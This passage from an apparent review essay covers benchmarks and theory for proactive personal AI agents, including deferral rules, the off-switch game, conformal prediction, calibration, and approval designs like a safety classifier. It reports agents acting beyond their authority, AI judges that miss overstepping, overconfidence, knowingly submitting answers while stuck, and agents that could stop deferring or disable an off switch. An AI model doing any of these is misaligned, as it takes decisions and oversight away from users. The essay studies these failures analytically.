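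Better timing accounts for little of this gain. When Liu and colleagues called the language model after every event but kept everything else the same, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant items with random ones reduced it by 8.6, so knowing what to help with apparently mattered more than timing. ProactiveBench may also understate the importance of timing. Its annotators rejected every possible suggestion at only about 14% of the test events, so few events can reveal that an agent speaks too often.

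Liu and colleagues tested models on pairs of events, one that needed help and one that didn't. The graph model gave the higher probability to the event that needed help 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model used as a filter. But the language models tested had only 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters, so a leading language model might well beat the graph model.

Speed is a better argument for the filter. It takes 14 milliseconds per event on a laptop, while the two language models that gave a direct yes or no took 162 and 1,157 milliseconds. This matters for software that may check on its user hundreds of times an hour. However, the filter's fixed threshold of 0.5 ignores the stakes, which Horvitz's rule takes into account.

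### Predicting when people will ask for help

ProactiveBench relies on annotators to decide when someone needs help, while *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's own behaviour. It draws on more than 500 hours of real computer activity, mostly from students. Models must predict from the previous five minutes whether the person was about to turn to an AI assistant. Judging from the scores, this happened at about half of the test moments. The researchers chose the other moments to resemble these.

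The best accuracy was 64.4%, from DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects, as two of the smaller models illustrate:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct answer | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step by step | 50.8% | 50.4% | 99.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct answer | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
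| Qwen3-VL-8B | Step by step | 41.0% | 32.7% | 17.1% | 22.4% |

Reasoning led Llama to see a need in almost every case. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, though its F1 score rose slightly. Qwen, by contrast, missed most of the needs. Tang and colleagues also report that models tended to overthink simple situations, imagining future problems instead of judging what the person needed at the time. For example, when the designer opens a spreadsheet, an agent could easily predict a formula error he hasn't made.

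Training on real behaviour helped much more than training on invented examples. With 741 real examples, Llama's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of invented examples raised it only to 62.1%. One difference is that real people ask for help in bursts, with long gaps between them. When a language model played the user, its requests were much more evenly spaced.

These were small or inexpensive models even in February 2026, so their scores are little evidence of how well the best current ones would do. ProAgentBench's definition of a need is a more lasting problem. The operations lead won't ask an AI about a renewal date she hasn't noticed, so the benchmark would count an agent's warning about it as a false alarm.

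Half of the test moments were also ones when people wanted help, a far higher share than in most people's inboxes. DeepSeek's figures imply that it flagged a need at 81% of those moments and at 52% of the others. If only 20 of every 1,000 moments called for help, then at the same rates it would catch 16 of them and raise about 510 false alarms, so about 3% of its suggestions would be right. The real figure should be better, because ordinary moments are probably easier to recognise than the benchmark's hard ones. But for half of its suggestions to be right, the agent could step in wrongly at no more than about one in sixty of the moments when help wasn't needed.

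### Finding a problem the user hasn't mentioned

The benchmark PROBE (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, *Beyond Reactivity*, 2025) tests whether a model can find a problem by itself. GPT-4.1 wrote its 1,000 cases about imaginary office workers. Each case has about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain evidence of one serious problem. The model has to find the evidence, describe the problem and pick the one action out of about 25 that would solve it. It also has to fill in the action's details, such as whom to write to.

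GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, averaging 40% for the final action. The right action with most of its important details earned half marks. GPT-4.1-mini described the problems about as well as the best models, but scored only 20% for the action. At the agency, a model like that might explain the new renewal date correctly but write to the wrong person about it.

Three people tried 25 cases each, with the irrelevant documents removed and the others summarised. They averaged 71% for identifying the problem and 67% for the action. The lowest individual score for identifying the problem was 46%. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that the length of the material is a large part of the difficulty, which seems right. But people still lost about a third of the marks on the short version, so some cases may have more than one sensible answer.

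Years of email won't fit into what a model can read at once, which is a serious obstacle for a personal agent. GPT-5-mini scored close to GPT-5 when it received all the documents, but only between 5% and 11% when it had to search for them in three common kinds of agent software.

Every case in PROBE contains a problem, so staying silent is never the right answer. An agent that assumed every inbox contained a problem could therefore get full marks.

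### Why do people reject unrequested help?

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both acting and holding back. The researchers built HALO-Arena, which contains the emails, calendars, chats, payments and files of 50 imaginary people. In each of its 400 scenarios, a need gradually emerges. They stopped the scenarios at different points, including some where it was too early or too late to help. An agent could then look through the records and take one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models and recorded what was wrong with each one they rejected.

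Here are the results for five of them. Each figure is a share of all the model's responses, and a response could have one fault of timing and one of depth:

| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Too late | Too little help | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
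| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. The two best models stayed silent much more often than most of the others. Qwen 3.8-27B was never wrongly silent, but only because it almost never stayed silent.

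Pei and colleagues also compared the two Gemini models at 623 moments that both had faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often. It gave acceptable help 6 points more often, but correctly stayed silent 21 points less often.

Correctly deciding to stay silent can take a lot of work. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 16.7 commands when it correctly stayed silent and 14.7 when it made an intervention that was accepted. Annotators accepted reminders more often when the agent had opened a relevant database or file (59%) than when it had not (41%). The gap narrowed to about 9 percentage points when the researchers compared reminders at the same points in the scenarios and allowed for differences between models.

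Even well-timed help often did too little or too much. Among the well-timed responses that annotators rejected, 53% of the reminders offered too little help, while 76% of the executed actions went too far. In one scenario, the agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same restriction in its context but added details that most people would consider helpful: a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning.

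When the researchers designed the scenarios, they decided how many stopping points came too early for help. The 61% depends partly on that decision, so it isn't an estimate of how often real agents overreach. Only one annotator judged each response, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that borderline help can be useful to one person and intrusive to another. The comparison between models is more reliable, because each annotator judged all the models on the same scenarios.

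### PROACTIVITY-GYM

HALO-Arena resets after every response, so an agent's decisions never affect what happens later. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROACTIVITY-GYM, where what an agent does one day can change what happens days later. Each of its ten scenarios lasts 7 to 10 simulated days and covers an area of life such as research, travel, shopping or health.

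In one scenario, Jordan is buying a monitor and has 20 minutes on his phone on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the purchase would take 10 minutes, and discussing the warranty would take all 20. Orders close at noon, but he can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should bring up the purchase now and postpone the warranty until Sunday.

There are three versions of Jordan. One wants to approve every change before the agent makes it. Another lets the agent save a purchase plan but not buy anything. The third lets it spend the £160 without asking. A language model writes Jordan's replies, but fixed rules determine what he approves, so an agent can't win his approval through persuasion.

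Oh and colleagues score four things:

- Task capability, from 0 to 100, is how well the agent finds needs and does the work.
- Timing is the share of runs in which the agent deals with the urgent task first and explicitly postpones the other. Each scenario has one such conflict.
- Depth match is the share of tasks on which the agent goes exactly as far as this user wants.
- Judged trust, from 1 to 5, is how much two AI judges think the user would trust the agent.

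They tested nine models in up to three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, for a total of 23 configurations. Each configuration played every scenario with every version of the user three times, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Here are the averages for six of the models:

| Model | Task capability | Timing | Depth match | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
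| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 3.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

Claude Opus 5 was far ahead on timing, but still got it wrong in almost half of its runs. It was much better at the work than Qwen 3.5 2B, a tiny model that could do very little of it, but scored only about ten points higher on depth match, which measures how well a model judges how far to go.

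The timing scores are low partly because the measure is strict. Across all configurations, agents gave the urgent task priority in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other task in only 11%. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase and left the warranty for Sunday without saying so would score zero. Jordan might not mind, though he couldn't tell whether the agent had postponed the warranty or forgotten it.

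The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 41.1% for timing in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but its depth match fell from 54.3% to 50.5%. A company can therefore change a personal agent's judgement considerably without changing the model, and may improve one part of that judgement while making another worse.

### Does a more capable agent have better judgement?

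Across individual runs, task capability correlated with timing at 0.31 and with depth match at 0.34, so it explains only about a tenth of the variation in either. An agent that did excellent work in a run was therefore only slightly more likely to respect the user's limits in that run.

But these correlations probably understate the connection between capability and timing. Each run contains only one timing decision, which is either right or wrong, so chance has a large effect on the results. Within each model family, the larger models did better on all four measures. More capable models seem to have better judgement, but an agent's capability score is a poor substitute for testing its judgement directly.

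When Oh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness at different levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning improved its capability and timing but barely helped it judge how far to go. Between no reasoning and the highest level, its capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and its timing from 10.0% to 17.2%, though timing was best at medium effort. Its depth match rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%, and most of that gain came at the lowest level of effort. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out what to do, while how far to go depends on a particular user's wishes, which the model has to look up or remember.

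An agent can also get a depth match of about 50% through opposite faults, either by acting without permission half the time or by asking for permission it already has. The second fault was very common in PROACTIVITY-GYM. When the user had told the agent to act alone, agents made no valid attempt to act in 77% of cases. Even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%.

This result is compatible with HALO's finding that agents mostly did too much. HALO counts early reminders as doing too much, and 69% of all the responses in HALO only drew the user's attention to something. In both tests, agents too often told the user about something when they should have stayed silent, as in HALO, or done the job, as in PROACTIVITY-GYM.

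### AI judges that overlook overstepping

Human annotators are expensive, so most of these benchmarks use language models as judges for at least part of the scoring. Language models are worse at judging whether an agent should have stepped in than at judging the quality of its work. When Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a judge in 2024, it approved all the suggestions that annotators had accepted, but also every suggestion made when the annotators saw no need for help. Lu's team had to train a special judge to fix this.

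The newer judges in PROACTIVITY-GYM have a similar weakness. Their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but at only 0.23 with depth match, which is whether the agent went as far as the user wanted. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.6 out of 5 for perceived competence and 4.7 for being easy to understand, although its depth matched on only about half of the tasks. People seem much less forgiving. In a study of 30 participants by Oh and colleagues, one such misstep sharply reduced trust.

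Training an agent on these judges' scores would therefore mostly reward good work, and could produce an agent that is competent but presumptuous. The depth match avoids this problem by checking depth against a written rule.

The two judges also gave different scores. Agents gave the urgent task priority in 57% of runs according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 31% according to Qwen 3.8-27B. Both judges ranked the configurations in nearly the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

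### Whose priorities do the benchmarks measure?

These results may not reflect real users' priorities. Jordan and the 50 people in HALO-Arena are fictional, and outsiders decided what they needed. In Lucca's study, outsiders were poor judges of which emails needed a reply.

This objection may also apply to other recent benchmarks. According to Pei and colleagues, π-Bench tests whether agents can work out unstated intentions over several sessions, PARE-Bench gives them working apps and a simulated user, and ProEvent tests when they respond and update a timetable during ongoing chats. ProAgentBench is the only benchmark in this section that takes its labels from what real people did for themselves, but those labels can't include needs that the person hadn't noticed.

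The objection is weaker for invented people than for real ones. The researchers put everything that matters to Jordan in his file, so the labels can be accurate. But as with the invented users in *KnowU-Bench*, this makes the test easier than real life. An agent can find every fact it needs by searching Jordan's records thoroughly, whereas a fact like the operations lead's plan to cut seats may not be in any record.

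For this reason, failures on these benchmarks are more informative than successes. An agent that ignores Jordan's clear instruction to ask before buying will probably ignore similar instructions from real users, but an agent that follows it may still misjudge a user who has never given one. With real users, though, the agent has the advantage of being able to learn from them for months instead of days.

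The results also go out of date quickly. PROACTIVITY-GYM's published results include Claude Opus 5 but not Claude Opus 5.5, which came second in HALO. Both studies predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, so the best current models may do considerably better. Claude Opus 5 already scored three times as high as Claude Sonnet 5 for timing. The studies also tested models in general-purpose or experimental software, not in Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots or Anthropic's Claude Duet. Changing the harness changed one model's timing score by 21 points, so nobody can infer a product's judgement from the score of the model inside it.

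A larger gap is that the scores, like those in *KnowU-Bench* and *ProPerSim*, mostly ignore stakes. PROACTIVITY-GYM gives some tasks more weight than others in its capability score, but every task counts equally towards depth match. In HALO, a reminder that comes a day early counts against an agent as much as a payment it had no authority to make. An agent could handle 95 of the operations lead's 100 messages perfectly and still cost the agency $6,000 if the supplier's notice is among the five it gets wrong.

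## When should the agent hand the decision back?

An agent that would mishandle five of the operations lead's 100 messages can avoid most of the harm by deferring to her on those five. This works only if the agent can tell which five they are and she decides better than it would have.

### What a review is worth

Suppose the agent finds a software seat that looks idle. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs it, in which case cancelling it is worth 10 to the operations lead. If a colleague still uses it, cancelling it is worth −60. Cancelling without asking is therefore worth

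0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If she checks first and always judges correctly, only the good cancellations go ahead, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Her review adds 6, so the agent should ask her if the review takes less than 6 units of her attention.

That 6 is the expected cost of an error, 10% of 60. The general rule is to defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. Chow studied this trade-off in 1970, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the usual form of the rule. If a wrong answer costs 1 and handing over costs *c*, a model should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If a review costs the operations lead 3 units and an error costs 60, *c* is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, so the agent should cancel a seat by itself only when it is at least 95% sure.

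The rule assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the operations lead wrongly approves half of the bad cancellations, those mistakes cost 0.05 × 60 = 3 on average. The result is then worth 6 instead of 9, so her review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.

Too many requests weaken the safeguard, because needless ones use up the user's attention and make her worse at answering the important ones. For example, if the agent asks her about ten seats, she might catch every bad cancellation. If her reviews add 60 units of benefit and each request takes attention worth 1 unit, the net gain is 50. If the agent then also asks about 40 harmless actions, she might begin to skim and catch only half of the bad cancellations. The reviews would now add 30 units and take 50, a net loss of 20, so she would be better off if the agent never asked her anything.

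### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed learning to defer, a method for deferring to a fallible person. Their model either makes a prediction or hands the case to the person. They train it on the final decision, whoever makes it, so it learns to hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor because it is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction itself. Madras and colleagues prove that considering only the model's uncertainty is equivalent to also considering the person's accuracy when the person's expected error is the same in every case.

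Mozannar and Sontag show that, when all mistakes are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking, the best policy is to defer to the expert whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model. They also point out that a simple model should concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard, even if this makes it worse at the rest.

By this standard, low confidence alone isn't a good enough reason to ask. If the login records make the agent 80% sure that a seat is idle, and the operations lead would be right only 70% of the time from memory, her opinion about the seat won't help much. But she knows whether she still wants to cut seats at all, and the agent doesn't, so it should ask her about that and use the records to judge which seats are idle.

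Both methods need examples that include the person's decision and the correct decision. A personal agent has many examples of its user's decisions but rarely finds out which were correct, so it would struggle to learn which kinds of decisions she tends to get wrong.

### The off-switch game

A rule that compares the agent's judgement with its user's can also tell the agent to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined when a machine would choose to remain under human control. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure whether a certain action would be good for her. It has three choices:

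- Act immediately, which gives her the value of the action, good or bad.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage of waiting is the expected benefit of the good outcomes or the expected harm of the bad ones, whichever is smaller. For the idle seat, these are 9 and 6, so waiting is worth 6 more than acting, as before. They conclude that machines are safer when they are appropriately uncertain about what people want.

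The proof assumes that the human knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly. The researchers point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A tired adult creates a similar problem. If the operations lead approves 97% of requests without reading them, waiting for her approval is worth 0.97 × 3 = 2.91, slightly less than the 3 from acting at once. An agent that only maximised expected value would stop asking her, even though nobody else is checking its work.

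Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed the case of a human who makes random mistakes, mostly about unimportant things, and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Even in this more general theory, the robot's willingness to defer depends on its estimates.

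A second objection is that the agent has less incentive to defer as it learns. Once it is 99% sure that a seat is idle, the expected loss from an error is only 0.6, so it won't ask if a review costs 1. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an essay on this difficulty, the "problem of fully updated deference". Acting without a review is fine if the 99% is accurate, but if the true figure is still 90%, the agent is skipping reviews that would be worth 6 each.

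In the original game, asking the human also has no drawback, and the robot has no other way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. A personal agent has many such sources, including its user's mail.

I don't think developers should rely on this theorem alone to keep an agent obedient. The game gives an uncertain agent a good reason to ask an attentive user, but agents can be overconfident and users can be inattentive.

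### Conformal prediction

An agent with unreliable confidence can still follow a statistical rule for when to ask. Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, an early system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It works like this:

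1. The researchers collect cases for which they know the right action (400 in KnowNo).
2. They record how much confidence the language model gave to the right action in each case.
3. They choose a success rate, such as 90%, and find the confidence that the right action reached in about 90% of the cases. Suppose this is 0.15.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

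Suppose an agent using this method assigns a confidence of 0.70 to accepting the account manager's invitation, 0.20 to declining it and 0.10 to proposing another time. Two options are above 0.15, so the agent asks her. If the figures were 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, it would accept.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, because a worse model asks more often. In one kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5. When a robot arm sorted food with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps. A simpler method with equally accurate plans asked at 72%. Few people would keep a personal agent that consulted them at more than half of its steps.

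The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, so an agent could be right on 95% of 90 routine messages and 45% of 10 unusual ones and still reach 90% overall. The supplier's notice would probably be among the unusual ones. The method also treats all mistakes alike, whether the agent orders the wrong lunch or cancels a seat that somebody needs.

New cases must also resemble the ones the researchers collected. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the right answer was in the set 90% of the time when a model worked alone, but only 74% of the time when it first read other agents' answers and they all gave the same wrong one. Personal agents that negotiate with one another could have this problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to collected cases that resemble the new one. On exam questions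 from unfamiliar subjects, this method came closer to the promised rate than the ordinary one.

Finally, Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the account manager picks the wrong option because she is in a hurry, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

Chow's rule needs an accurate probability of error, and current agents often don't have one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

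| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Looking at the finished work didn't seem to help the models judge whether they had succeeded. Their estimates from before starting were slightly better at separating successes from failures than their estimates afterward, though the differences could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a plausible solution is reassuring even when it is wrong. During the work, GPT and Claude usually became less confident, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail.

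Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced their overconfidence. GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, and a developer could make that adjustment more accurately with a simple statistical correction. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so the search may have produced real information.

Newer and smaller models have the same weakness. In *Blind Spots* (2026), researchers asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

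An agent can also judge its own accuracy well on average but badly on particular types of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they handed decisions to a human. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But depending on the type of case, it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points or overestimated it by up to 27. An agent like this would ask needlessly about some things and act on others when it should have asked.

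Training can partly help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a small agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail. A personal agent trained this way might learn that it is bad at contract renewals without noticing that it has misread a particular contract.

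Most of these tasks have a right answer that a computer can check. A personal agent will have far fewer outcomes to learn from, because decisions like declining an invitation aren't tested this way.

### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can recognize that it is uncertain and still not ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops in a motor race without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts.

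With all the facts, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved only 4% to 24%. Here are the results for the database tasks:

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
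| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent needs every missing fact to solve a task. An agent that found each of four facts 80% of the time would find all four only 41% of the time. Real tasks often don't require every missing fact, but the models still asked about only a small share of them.

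The GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude often did notice, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Better calibration would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed to act differently when it recognised that it was stuck.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so knowing when to ask seems to be partly a general skill.

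Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still have asked at the wrong moments.

### Three designs for approval

If an agent's judgement about when to ask is unreliable, the simplest alternative is for its developer to write a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments and messages to clients. The user can read the list and predict what the agent will do, and a persuasive email can't change the list.

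A list of actions that need the user's approval sorts them by type, and "send an email" covers both a thank-you note and a resignation. If the agent has to ask before sending a resignation, it also has to ask before sending every thank-you note.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test how carefully people checked requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the program and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who did fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

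If the operations lead caught 13.6% of bad cancellations, her review of each seat would add 0.8 instead of 6. If she caught 5%, it would add 0.3, which is hardly worth reading a message for. The testers were probably less careful than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as they received more requests.

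People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans leave more room for disagreement, which must explain some of the difference. Still, the operations lead's agent should probably show her one plan to cancel ten seats instead of asking her about each one.

The second design uses a classifier to judge actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and Claude Duet uses the same classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the system always allows actions that only read information, as well as edits to files in the user's project, which she can review and undo. The classifier, a separate model, checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.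 If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In an earlier test on work by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it did publish the 17% miss rate.

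In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. A personal agent will face this problem constantly, as the café owner's inspection showed.

A classifier for dangerous actions will also miss actions that are bad only for a particular user, such as wrongly accepting a client meeting on the account manager's behalf.

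A third design, which learns thresholds for each user, could take this into account, but it has the least evidence behind it. The closest work is by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who trained a small model to calculate the expected loss from a mistake before deciding. The model chose correctly in almost every test, even on a subject that wasn't in its training. But the researchers told it how accurate its predictions were and how bad a mistake would be. Without the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. So a model can learn to apply a threshold, but we don't yet know whether it can learn the right one from a user's behaviour.

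Learning from approvals would be especially risky. If a user habitually approves requests without reading them, the agent will learn to stop asking about dangerous actions as well as harmless ones.

The three designs work best together. A short fixed list can cover the few actions that would do serious harm, a classifier can check the rest, and learned thresholds can adjust how often the agent asks about ordinary matters. Auto mode already combines the first two. For example, its classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside service, so the user has to send them herself or leave auto mode.

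### Limits that inference can't override

The fixed list should include any action the user hasn't permitted and any irreversible action that would cause severe harm. Tang and colleagues argue for removing such actions before the agent compares its options. The evidence on calibration strengthens their argument, because the agent is most likely to skip a review when it is very confident, and very confident agents are often wrong. The off-switch game doesn't solve this problem, since its argument for deferring weakens as the agent becomes more certain or its user less attentive, while a fixed limit still applies in both cases.

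Such limits apply only to executing an action. The agent can still prepare the cancellation, suggest it and interrupt the operations lead if the deadline is close, so the limits don't require inaction, which can also do harm. A limit leaves the lead worse off only when she can't answer in time or would have preferred not to be asked.

Sometimes that cost is large. Imagine that she is on a long flight on October 31, and her agent is 95% sure that she wants to cancel ten idle seats before the plan renews. Cancelling them would save $6,000 if the agent is right and cost the agency $10,000 in lost work if it is wrong. The expected gain is

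0.95 × $6,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $5,200

An agent without permission to cancel the seats has to give up this expected gain. If its 95% confidence is accurate, the limit has made the agency worse off. But if the agent is right only 60% of the time, cancelling the seats would lose $400 on average. Overconfidence of 35 percentage points would be normal for the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The agent can't tell from its own confidence whether the 95% is accurate.

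The agent can avoid most of this problem by asking earlier. In mid-October, it could say, "If I can't reach you on October 31, may I cancel the seats nobody has used since summer?" She still makes the decision, with time to think about it, and can answer in a few seconds.

How often the limits apply depends on what counts as irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A personal agent sends far more messages, and if each one needed approval, the user would go back to approving them without reading. The limits should therefore cover messages that commit the user to something or reveal something private, but not routine ones such as thank-you notes.

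Emergencies that nobody foresaw remain a problem. If the supplier's notice arrives while the operations lead is on a flight and the plan renews before she lands, an agent that respects her limits will let it renew. It is reasonable to accept an occasional $6,000 loss to prevent the agent from canceling her colleagues' accounts on a wrong guess. A user who disagrees can give her agent broader permission, as long as she grants it herself and the agent doesn't infer it.

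## How far do people want an agent to go, and how do they react when it misjudges?

The right limits for an agent depend partly on how much its user wants to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant judged one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

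People were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). The other six areas averaged between 1.93 and 2.26. People also disagreed a lot within areas. In personal finance, for example, 17.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none".

According to the survey's figures, the area of life accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between tasks in the same area, and chance, but the results don't show how much comes from each. An agent that knew only that an item was about money would therefore know very little about how far its user wanted it to go.

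Trust was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more automation. This result is partly circular, because someone who trusts an agent with a task will naturally say the agent should do more of it. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead. They wanted less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling.

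The stakes of a task didn't significantly predict how much people wanted to hand over once Wheeler and colleagues had allowed for trust and the other factors. This held for both measures of stakes, which were how much the task affected people's own long-term well-being or identity and how much it affected people they cared about. Stakes may still matter indirectly, since people may trust an agent less when more depends on it. But an agent shouldn't treat willingness to delegate as a sign that something is unimportant. The operations lead might hand over every software renewal because she finds them tedious, even though one could cost her $6,000.

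### Why one scale isn't enough

A single scale from manual to automatic assumes that people who want the AI to do more want to be less involved themselves. In the survey, how much collaboration people thought a task needed didn't predict how much of it they wanted the AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues therefore distinguish four things:

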